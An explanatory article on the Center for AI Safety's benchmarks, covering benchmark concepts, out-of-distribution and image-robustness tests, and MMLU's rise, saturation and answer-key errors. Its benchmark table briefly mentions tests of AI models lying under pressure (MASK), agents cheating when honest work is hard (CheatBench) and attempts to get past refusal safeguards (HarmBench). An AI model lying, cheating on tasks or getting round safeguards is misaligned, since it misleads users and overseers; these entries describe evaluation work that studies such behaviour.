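# The Center for AI Safety's benchmarks and their influence on AI research

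## What a benchmark is, and the Center for AI Safety's record of building them

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and government testers use benchmarks to look for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and its director, the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, have built unusually many benchmarks. They include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists in many fields; and the Remote Labor Index, a set of projects of the kind that companies pay freelancers to do.

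### A test with ten questions

Suppose a bicycle shop wants to know which chatbot gives the best repair advice, and a researcher builds a benchmark to find out. The tasks she writes are forty multiple-choice questions with four options each. One is about which part has probably worn out when a new chain skips under hard pedalling. Two mechanics supply the reference answers, and the researcher marks each chatbot's choices against them. Her metric, the rule that turns the marks into a score, is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. If she had let chatbots skip questions and taken off a point for each wrong answer, chatbots that guessed less often would have had an advantage, and the ranking might have changed.

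She publishes thirty of the questions with their answers as the training split, which developers may use for practice. Only the remaining ten, the test split, count towards the score, because a system that has encountered a question before may be remembering the answer rather than working it out.

A chatbot now scores five out of ten, which means little on its own. Blind guessing among four options earns two and a half points on average, which is the test's chance level. Five is therefore a third of the way from chance to a perfect score: (5 − 2.5) / (10 − 2.5) = 1/3. Luck also matters on such a short test. A guesser gets five or more right about 8% of the time, so if twenty developers each entered a chatbot that knew nothing about bicycles, the researcher should expect one or two to score at least five.

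She also needs a human baseline, the score that people get on the same questions. Ordinary cyclists average five and working mechanics average nine, so whether a chatbot that scores seven is above human level depends on which group she compares it with. A fair comparison would also state whether the people could look things up.

The mechanics lose only one point, because the reference answer to question six is wrong. A chatbot with perfect knowledge can therefore expect to score at most nine. Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest score the test allows. The best chatbot scores seven, which leaves two points of headroom.

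A year later, five chatbots score nine out of ten. The test is now saturated, meaning that top systems score too high for it to separate them, even though they may still differ a great deal on harder repairs. Tests of far more serious skills have the same problem. In July 2026, weeks before a US deadline for new testing standards, Constantin reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that leading models were becoming too capable for the benchmarks for hacking ability.

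Adding more questions of the same kind would make scores depend less on luck, but it would not fix saturation. For a chatbot that gets 70% of such questions right in the long run, the standard error (the typical error due to which questions happen to be chosen) is about 14 percentage points on ten questions and about 1.4 on a thousand.

Suppose someone copies the ten test questions and their answers onto a cycling forum, and a developer's web crawler collects the page. The presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data is called contamination. The developer's next chatbot scores ten, although a chatbot that knew every correct answer would score nine, because it has learned the wrong answer listed for question six. Real contamination is rarely this easy to detect, so researchers look for it by rewording the questions, or writing new ones of equal difficulty, and checking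 whether scores fall. They can also keep the test split secret, but then outsiders can't find mistakes like the one in question six.

Even a clean, unsaturated test may measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. The bike shop wants a chatbot that can help a customer who writes that the bike "makes a noise". The benchmark rewards picking one of four options, and a chatbot could do well on it because the researcher tends to make the correct option the longest. CAIS has raised this kind of doubt about its own field. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety or mostly a model's general capability.

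### Dan Hendrycks and the founding of the centre

Hendrycks's first paper introduced GELU, a formula that sets how much of a signal each artificial neuron passes on. He and Kevin Gimpel devised it in 2016, during Hendrycks's undergraduate internship, and it became a standard part of language models such as BERT and GPT. In an interview with the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, he said he wanted to show that he could "learn the ropes" before moving to safety research. He took the philosophy "You look at the number" from computer vision, where he had done most of his training and where researchers settled arguments by comparing results on image tasks.

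Hendrycks carried that habit into safety during his doctoral work at the University of California, Berkeley, where Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song advised him. His dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety* (2022), introduces the work on reliability under the heading "Laying Foundations through Well-Chosen Tasks". He first built ways to score how models handle damaged or unfamiliar inputs, then looked for training techniques that improved the scores.

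ImageNet-C, which he made with Thomas Dietterich, consists of photographs with standard kinds of damage such as blur and noise. The dissertation also explains that fixing the list of damage types made it harder for researchers to report only those on which their own method did best, and that including many types made the test harder to game.

In 2022 Hendrycks finished his doctorate and founded CAIS with Oliver Zhang. The data company Cause IQ dates the charity's formation to April of that year in its profile, *Center for AI Safety*. According to its home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, CAIS's mission is to reduce such risks by doing safety research, building the field of safety researchers and advocating safety standards.

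The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) states two principles at the top of its *AI Safety Research* page. It seeks to develop "foundational benchmarks and methods", and it does not pursue research that makes a model safer by making it more capable in general. Further down, the page lists Humanity's Last Exam, the Remote Labor Index and the puzzle test EnigmaEval under the label "Capability Benchmark". This is consistent with the second principle, since measuring an ability is different from improving it, but it leaves open whether the benchmarks help others make models more capable.

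Hendrycks is also safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and in November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares training data and evaluations for AI developers. Each company pays him a salary of one dollar. Scale AI has been CAIS's partner on several benchmarks.

### The benchmarks by date

The table below lists the main benchmarks by year of first release. Where no partner organisation stands out, the last column names some co-authors.

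| Period | Benchmark | Year | What it tests | Partners or co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before CAIS | Baseline for out-of-distribution detection | 2016 | Whether a model's confidence reveals its mistakes and inputs unlike its training data | Kevin Gimpel |
| Before CAIS | ImageNet-C | 2019 | Recognising objects in photographs with blur, noise, weather effects and other damage | Thomas Dietterich |
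| Before CAIS | ImageNet-A | 2019 | Recognising objects in natural photographs that mislead image classifiers | Steven Basart, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Before CAIS | ImageNet-R | 2020 | Recognising objects in sculpture, origami and other renditions | Steven Basart, Norman Mu, Justin Gilmer |
| Before CAIS | ETHICS | 2020 | Predicting moral judgements under several ethical theories | Collin Burns, Andrew Critch, Jacob Steinhardt |
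| Before CAIS | MMLU | 2020 | School, university and professional knowledge | Collin Burns, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Before CAIS | MATH | 2021 | Competition mathematics | Collin Burns, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Before CAIS | Jiminy Cricket | 2021 | Whether agents in text adventure games avoid immoral acts | Mantas Mazeika, Andy Zou, Bo Li |
| At CAIS | MACHIAVELLI | 2023 | The trade-off between earning rewards and behaving ethically | Alexander Pan, Jun Shern Chan |
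| At CAIS | HarmBench | 2024 | Whether models refuse harmful requests when someone tries to get round their safeguards | Bo Li, David Forsyth |
| At CAIS | WMDP | 2024 | Knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | Scale AI |
| At CAIS | Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Expert-level academic questions | Scale AI |
| At CAIS | EnigmaEval | 2025 | Long puzzles that combine text and images | Scale AI |
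| At CAIS | MASK | 2025 | Whether models lie under pressure | Scale AI |
| At CAIS | Virology Capabilities Test | 2025 | Specialist knowledge of virology | SecureBio |
| At CAIS | Remote Labor Index | 2025 | Completing freelance projects | Scale AI |
| At CAIS | A Definition of AGI | 2025 | The range of cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | 30 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Eric Schmidt |
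| At CAIS | CheatBench | 2026 | How often AI agents cheat when honest work is difficult | Long Phan, Stephen Yang |

MMLU and MATH are an odd fit in this record, because Hendrycks made both before CAIS existed and both measure general ability. Neither has a chapter in his dissertation, and neither appears on CAIS's research page, although the page includes ImageNet-C and other papers that predate the organisation. Yet Hendrycks's homepage lists MMLU among his main contributions, and a short biography from a conference hosted by the Singapore government, SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, credits him with both.

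### Benchmarks beside the centre's other work

Besides writing tests, CAIS develops safety methods such as "circuit breakers", which interrupt a model when it begins to produce dangerous output. Its *Work overview* also lists courses, a textbook and a computing cluster that outside safety researchers can use for free.

CAIS also organised the May 2023 Statement on AI Risk, which called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its political arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In November 2026 Hendrycks went further and called for a pause in training frontier models, as Constantin reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (2026).

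Whether benchmarks are CAIS's main influence on the field is a matter of judgement, and the evidence is mixed. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which reproduces figures from the charity's tax filing for 2023, shows $2.8 million for the compute cluster and $1.2 million for building the research community, neither of which is a benchmark programme. Spending is a weak guide to influence, though, since a set of questions costs far less than a compute cluster and can be reused by anyone.

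Benchmarks feature prominently in the Center for AI Safety's (CAIS) accounts of its work. *AISN #45* (2024), a newsletter reviewing the year, highlighted six pieces of research. Three were benchmarks (WMDP, HarmBench and Humanity's Last Exam, then still in preparation), and a fourth, the *Safetywashing* paper, examined benchmarks in general. As part of its field-building, CAIS also offered $250,000 in prizes for building new safety tests, through a competition named SafeBench. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* include why CAIS focuses on "research benchmarks and metrics".

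According to the newsletter, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes relied on HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. That use affected how governments examined a model, but it does not show that the benchmark mattered more than, for example, a statement signed by the chief executives of three leading AI companies.

The record of these benchmarks bears on two questions. The first is whether choosing what to measure influences what gets researched. *understanding benchmarks and motivating evaluations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a general reason to think it does, arguing that researchers cannot make systematic progress on capabilities or safety without standard measurements. Hendrycks acted on a similar view in 2016, when he and Gimpel proposed a new test setup to revive work on anomaly detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training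 data. A benchmark's popularity alone does not show that it influenced research, because researchers may adopt a test for a subject they were about to take up anyway.

The other question is whether publishing capability tests speeds up the race to build stronger AI, by giving developers a target and a way to advertise that they have hit it. CAIS has ruled out safety research that works by raising general capabilities, and its director now wants companies to pause frontier training. If the tests do speed up the race, some of CAIS's best-known work has contributed to the training he wants paused.

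## 2016 to 2021: tests of image classifiers on damaged and unfamiliar inputs

The earliest benchmarks in this record test image classifiers, models that assign a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes such as "dragonfly" or "lighthouse". Researchers usually trained and tested these models on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and by 2015 classifiers did so well on it that some people called them "superhuman". Their accuracy fell steeply under distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it meets later. Between 2016 and 2021, Hendrycks and his co-authors built a series of tests for this weakness. Researchers have used these tests for years, so they offer some evidence on whether benchmarks steer research.

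### Noticing an unfamiliar input

A classifier for handwritten digits will label even a photograph of a truck as a digit. Ideally, it would also signal that something is wrong. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested whether a classifier's confidence could serve as that signal.

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score, then dividing each result by the total. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the highest probability, here 67%, as the confidence score. Because exponentials grow so fast, this confidence score is often too high. Raising the top raw score from 2 to 4 increases the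 confidence to 94%. One of their digit classifiers had an average confidence of 91% on images of random noise.

They therefore measured only whether familiar inputs get higher scores than unfamiliar ones. Their main metric was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of familiar inputs a detector accepts against the share of unfamiliar inputs it wrongly accepts, at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, so random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

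Suppose three familiar images score 95%, 80% and 60%, and two unfamiliar ones score 70% and 50%. The familiar image scores higher in five of the six possible familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Only the order matters, so a classifier can be overconfident about everything and still have a high AUROC. On the random noise, AUROC was 90% even though average confidence was 91%, because real digits usually scored higher.

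The simple method worked surprisingly well. With a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it separated familiar images from pictures of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. It did poorly when familiar and unfamiliar inputs were similar. For a grammar-tagging model trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the AUROC was only 61%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel assembled their test setup from existing datasets, and other researchers soon beat the baseline on it. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, a method that builds on their observation about softmax scores and widens the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly,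 Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, credits the 2016 paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes the baseline as still "nontrivial to surpass".

### Photographs with blur, noise and snow

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital effects such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each has five levels of severity, the mildest barely visible and the strongest enough to ruin the image. Researchers were to train networks on ordinary photographs and use the corrupted ones only for testing, because a network trained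 on one kind of blur often fails on another.

Some corruptions are much harder than others. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

Corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

For Gaussian noise, the grain that appears in photographs shot in low light, AlexNet's error rates over the five severities average 88.6% and add up to 443 points. Those of ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015, add up to about 354, so its corruption error is 354/443 = 0.80, which the paper reports as 80. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE was 76.7. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and worse models can score higher. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be very small,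 scored 104.4.

ResNet-50 scored much better than AlexNet on this measure, but it also made fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore computed a second measure, relative mCE, which counts only the errors that damage adds. Gaussian noise added about 47 points to ResNet-50's error rate and 45 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 1.04. Over all corruptions, ResNet-50's relative mCE was 105, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. Classifiers had become more accurate over the years, but damaging the images still raised their error rates by about as much as before.

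A companion dataset, ImageNet-P, measures how often a classifier's predicted class flips as an image changes slightly from frame to frame in a short sequence, for example by growing brighter. In sequences where objects changed slightly in size, the network ResNet-18's predicted class changed between neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time.

Critics objected to both the choice of corruptions and the averaging. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C has several kinds of noise and blur but no rotated, shifted or partly hidden objects. *CNS-Bench* (2025) shows that the ranking of models can change with the severity of the damage, which a single average does not show.

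Researchers soon began developing training methods to improve results on ImageNet-C. One of the best known is AugMix (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), a form of data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images. AugMix makes three copies of a photograph, applies one to three simple operations such as rotation to each, blends the results in random proportions, and blends that mixture with the original. It also penalises the network when its predictions for the original and the altered versions differ. AugMix reduced the mCE of a ResNet-50 from 80.6 (the baseline in that paper's own training set-up) to 68.4. On ImageNet-P, it reduced the flip rate, which is also relative to AlexNet's, from 57.2% to 37.4%.

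The AugMix team removed operations that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast and brightness, but that may not have been enough to ensure a fair test of such methods. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, which found that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. If so, part of the progress came from training models on images similar to those in the test.

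### Photographs that a classifier gets wrong

ImageNet-A contains undamaged photographs of ordinary objects, and it is much harder for classifiers than ImageNet-C. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built it by adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the items that chosen existing models, here two versions of ResNet-50, get wrong.

For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. They showed each classifier ten crops of every photograph and deleted the photograph if either classifier got any crop right or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, which left 8,925. To prevent one kind of mistake from dominating, they limited how often each confusion between two classes could appear, which left 1,452. Finally, they picked 80 clear pictures by hand. The full set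 has 7,500 images in 200 classes.

Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on normal ImageNet photographs from those classes, but a newly trained ResNet-50 got only 2.17% right on ImageNet-A. People can still recognize most of the ImageNet-A photographs. The graduate students who built the set got about 90% right, by the paper's estimate. Many of the classifiers' mistakes came from background and texture. For example, they tended to mistake a hummingbird feeder for a hummingbird and a patch of snow for a shovel.

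ImageNet-O applies the same idea to the 2016 problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The team selected 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of them. The softmax baseline did no better than chance on this set.

A score of 2% does not estimate how often a classifier fails in ordinary use, because only about 11% of the dragonfly photographs passed the first filter and fewer than one in a thousand reached the final set. A more serious objection is that the set is tuned against ResNet-50, the model used to filter it. ResNet-50 therefore does badly by design, and a network that makes different mistakes has an advantage even if it makes just as many.

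Hendrycks and colleagues replied that networks they had not used as filters also misclassify most of the images. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored around 2%. This is good evidence that classifiers of the time shared weaknesses. But models tended to score higher the more they differed from ResNet-50. Res2Net-50, a modified version, reached 14.6%, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer with about as many parameters but a different architecture, reached 19.0%. These may simply have been better models, and DeiT's training included an augmentation that adds about four points to a ResNet's score. Determining whether they scored higher for that reason or because they differed from the filter would require a second set of images filtered with a transformer. Until models are compared on such a set, ImageNet-A is more reliable as evidence that a weakness exists than as a ranking of models.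 The same caution applies to Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers later filtered its questions against language models.

Methods that had done well on ImageNet-C helped little on ImageNet-A. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy to only 3.8%, and CutMix, the best augmentation the team tried, raised it to only 7.3%.

### Checking claims against several tests at once

By 2020 researchers disagreed about what makes a classifier robust. Some recommended data augmentation. Others, including Rohan Taori and colleagues, argued that doing better on artificially damaged images, such as those in ImageNet-C, does not make classifiers more robust to natural changes, and that higher accuracy on ordinary images and more training data matter most. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues attributed the disagreement largely to researchers each treating a single benchmark as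 decisive. They built four new test sets and compared the proposed remedies across them.

The best known of the four, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet's collectors had asked for photographs only. A standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary images from these classes and 63.9% on the renditions. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken, for comparison with ImageNet-C's simulated blur. DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, angle and visibility of clothes, and StreetView StoreFronts varies the country, year and camera.

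The table combines the paper's results on the main remedies with its additional results on ImageNet-A. "Self-attention" means network components that relate distant parts of an image to each other.

| Remedy | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | Helped | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no help |
| Self-attention | Helped | Helped | Little or no help | Helped | Little or no help |
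| Diverse data augmentation | Helped | Helped | Helped | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Pretraining on more labelled images | Helped | Helped | Little or no help | Helped | Little or no help |

No remedy worked in every case. The team tested only augmentation on the shopfronts. A classifier trained on North American pictures had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures from North America and 56.7% on pictures from France, and the best augmentation reduced the French figure only to 55.4%.

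The results partly supported the idea that classifiers rely too much on texture. Augmentations that scramble texture helped with renditions, which change an object's texture, but not with French shopfronts, so texture cannot be the whole explanation. Accuracy on ordinary images is a good predictor of a model's robustness, but some methods improved robustness far more than it implied, so the claim that it determines robustness was too strong.

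Hendrycks and colleagues thought they had refuted sceptics of tests that use artificially damaged images. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on naturally blurred photographs, and augmentation helped on ImageNet-R too. These results refute the blanket claim that gains on artificial damage never transfer, but they don't support calling this a "resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks, as the researchers did. Blur is only one kind of corruption, and augmentation did little for ImageNet-A or the two datasets with natural changes of camera, viewpoint and place.

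The paper also introduced DeepAugment, which creates training images by passing photographs through a second neural network and randomly disturbing that network's internal calculations. Together with AugMix, it cut ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. A copy of the ImageNet-C leaderboard on ecosyste.ms lists the combination with an mCE of 53.6. That leaderboard accepts only ResNet-50 networks trained on ordinary ImageNet. Because entrants can change little besides the training method, the rule favoured research on methods such as augmentation.

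### What raised the scores later

In the 2020 paper, pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has ten times as many labelled images, barely helped on ImageNet-R. Pretraining on about a billion Instagram pictures with hashtags cut a larger network's error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues were wary of this gain because Instagram has many drawings and paintings, and ImageNet-R may involve little distribution shift for a model trained on them.

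Scores since then have risen mostly with bigger models and broader data. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a model that learns from unlabelled images, scored 34.1% on ImageNet-A in its small version, 55.5% in its medium version and 71.4% in its large version. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for DINOv2's successor and for Meta's Perception Encoder, which learns from images paired with text. The next table compares both with ResNet-50.

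| Model | ImageNet-C (lower is better) | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-R accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 2.2% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 with the best augmentation described above | 53.6 | 7.3% | 46.8% |
| DINOv3 | 19.6 | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| Perception Encoder | 22.7 | 89.0% | 92.2% |

The comparison is rough because the newer models use higher-resolution images, and DINOv3 has 7 billion parameters while ResNet-50 has 25 million. Still, augmentation accounted for less than half of the total improvement on ImageNet-C, about a fifth on ImageNet-R, and very little on ImageNet-A. Perception Encoder is now within a point of the human estimate for ImageNet-A, which leaves almost no room for improvement on that benchmark.

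The tests clearly directed one line of research. ODIN, AugMix and DeepAugment all addressed problems that Hendrycks's benchmarks had defined, though he and his co-authors made two of the three. There is much less evidence that the tests directed the work that eventually raised scores the most. The teams behind the large models wanted general-purpose vision systems, and robustness sets fill only a few columns in their long tables of results. The tests may still have influenced these teams somewhat. The abstract of *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports an average "ImageNet robustness" of 86.6, so its developers evidently thought robustness scores worth competing on.

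High scores may also overstate how well these models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression as ImageNet-C. A model trained on such data could be used to this damage without having seen any of the test images. Training on Instagram photos raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

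They designed six odder distortions to test the models on something new, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with image patches. One large web-trained model scored 99.8% on clean photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the patched images. Nineteen volunteers who took the same test in a laboratory also found these pictures hard. On every distortion, the best model roughly matched or beat the best volunteer, although models and people often failed on different images. Familiarity with the damage therefore can't explain all of the improvement since 2019.

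Researchers still use the old test sets. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R among its five "standard" tests of robustness, and *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a smaller relative of ImageNet-C, to study models including DINOv3. The weakness these sets were built to expose also persists. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much everyday edits change the internal summary of an image in six large models from OpenAI and Meta. They found that the models were generally not robust, and that edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes could lower accuracy in applications built on them.

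## 2020 onward: MMLU, the test of school and professional knowledge

By 2020, language models were matching people on each new test within about a year, as they had on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, and SuperGLUE, its harder replacement from 2019. Yet they still did badly at much that people can do. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) argued that such tests covered linguistic skill, or common sense that almost every child has, but not most of what a model could learn from reading Wikipedia and thousands of books. The paper introduced MMLU to fill that gap.

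### How the exam works

MMLU has 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and 15,908 questions with four options each. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exams. One mathematics question uses made-up units: if 4 daps equal 7 yaps, and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, how many daps equal 42 baps? The answer is 40. In one law question, an encyclopedia salesman ignores a "no salesmen" sign and is injured by a bomb buried in the driveway, and the test-taker must decide whether he can claim damages.

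Unlike most earlier benchmarks, MMLU has no large training set, because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what models had already learned from huge amounts of text in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. They compared this to the way people learn law, mostly from books and not from practice tests. Each subject has five questions as worked examples. Across all subjects, another 1,540 questions are for adjusting settings, and the remaining 14,000 or so count towards the score.

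The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject. A "few-shot" test then includes up to five solved examples, which a "zero-shot" test omits. The prompt ends with the question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next piece of text, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. The score is the share of all questions answered correctly.

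### First scores and the estimate for experts

Most models did little better than the 25% expected from random guessing. Three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with up to 13 billion parameters, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%. The full version, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. The best result was 48.9%, from UnifiedQA, a much smaller model that its developers had trained further on other question-answering datasets.

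GPT-3's knowledge was uneven. It got 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, and did better on college medicine (47.4%) than on elementary mathematics (29.9%). It could spell out the acronym for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

The figure for human experts, 89.8%, is much rougher than these scores. Where Hendrycks and colleagues had results from the original exams, they used the 95th-percentile score, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess". The figure therefore estimates how a group of top candidates would score if each answered only questions from their own field. Non-specialists hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, scored 34.5%.

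### From research test to headline number

In 2022 researchers were still using MMLU to compare models that scored barely above chance. *UL2* (2022) introduced a 20-billion-parameter model of the same name and reported a score of 39.2% for it, compared with 27.5% for a version of the older T5. Forecasters also tried to predict scores on MMLU and on MATH, Hendrycks's mathematics benchmark.

By 2023, companies were citing MMLU scores when they launched products. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists MMLU first in its table of academic benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 75.2% for the best earlier model. OpenAI also used software to translate the questions into 26 languages, and in 24 of them GPT-4 beat every earlier model's score in English.

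Google gave MMLU even more prominence in December 2023, when *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced the company's new models and named MMLU before any other benchmark. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini Ultra, which scored 90.0%, was the first model to "outperform human experts" on it. Gizmodo reported that a Google DeepMind vice president called MMLU the "industry standard benchmark".

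The claim about experts was weak. The score of 90.04% was 0.24 points above a human estimate that was partly guesswork, and the standard error of a score near 90% on 14,000 questions is about 0.25 points.

The comparison with GPT-4 was also flawed, because the two models were prompted differently. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Gemini Ultra wrote out several chains of reasoning for each question, for example 8 or 32, and gave their shared answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it answered directly, without written reasoning. GPT-4 had simply picked a letter after seeing five examples. Google acknowledged the difference in a note on its product page.

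The table shows how scores rose, with the year in which each result appeared.

| Model | Year | MMLU score | How the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% | After five examples |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | 48.9% | After training on other question sets |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 70.0% | After five examples |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% | After five examples |
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | 90.0% | By agreement among several chains of reasoning |
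| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% | With written reasoning |
| o1 | 2025 | 92.8% | Without examples, on a sample of questions |

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that progress on MMLU had stalled after GPT-4. In the first half of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude and a large Llama 3 model all scored between 86% and 87%. The paper also reported that GPT-4o improved by more than ten points on MATH but by only about one on MMLU. MMLU therefore stopped separating the top models before most of them had reached 90%. By January 2025 they had passed that mark, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gave this as a reason for building a harder exam.

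### Why developers adopted it

MMLU is easy to run because a model only has to choose a letter, which a computer can mark. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because researchers had no standard way to grade free text. The test also needs no special training run, and it reduces 57 subjects to one number that a general reader can understand. Wang and colleagues credit its broad coverage and high quality for making it the de facto standard. Its timing also helped, because it appeared just as the largest models began to beat chance, and the 46-point gap between GPT-3's score and the estimated expert score left room for several years of visible progress.

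It is less clear whether MMLU changed what developers worked on. They were already training larger models on more text, which would have raised scores on almost any test of knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for research on law and moral judgement, where GPT-3 was close to guessing, but the companies advertised the overall average. There is clearer evidence of a smaller effect. Google used MMLU's validation questions to decide how many of Gemini's reasoning chains had to agree, so it fitted at least the model's method of answering to the test.

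### Errors in the questions

MMLU's answer key contains many mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. The experts first judged whether each question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct and whether the key marked that option. The checked questions form a new dataset, MMLU-Redux.

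More than 9% of the sampled questions had an error. However, the sample gives every subject equal weight, and some of the subjects with the highest error rates have few questions in MMLU. After adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have an error.

Virology had by far the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked. In about a third, the answer key marked the wrong option. The reference answer to one question is to send the US army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Other errors probably came from converting the students' material into the four-option format. In some college chemistry questions, part of the question became option A and the original option D was missing. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it does not include.

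These errors limit how high a score can go, as the faulty question did in the bicycle test. A test-taker who knows everything gets all the sound questions right, and they make up 93.51% of the test. If she never matches the key on a faulty question, she scores 93.5%. If she matches it one time in four, as a guesser would, she scores 93.51 + 6.49/4 = 95.1%. She might do slightly better by working out what a garbled question was meant to ask. But a model that scored 98% would very probably have learned some of the key's mistakes.

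The o1 score of 92.8% leaves almost no room for improvement. It comes from *LAG-MMLU* (2025), which tested models on a sample of MMLU questions and gives a standard error of 1.2 points. The score is 0.7 to 2.3 points below the ceiling, so the sample can't show whether o1 had any room left to improve.

MMLU's faulty questions also change the comparison with human experts. The 89.8% estimate came from results on the original exams, which presumably had sound answer keys. Experts at that level would lose marks on those questions and score roughly 84% to 86% on MMLU. GPT-4 had already matched them by that measure in March 2023, nine months before Google's announcement.

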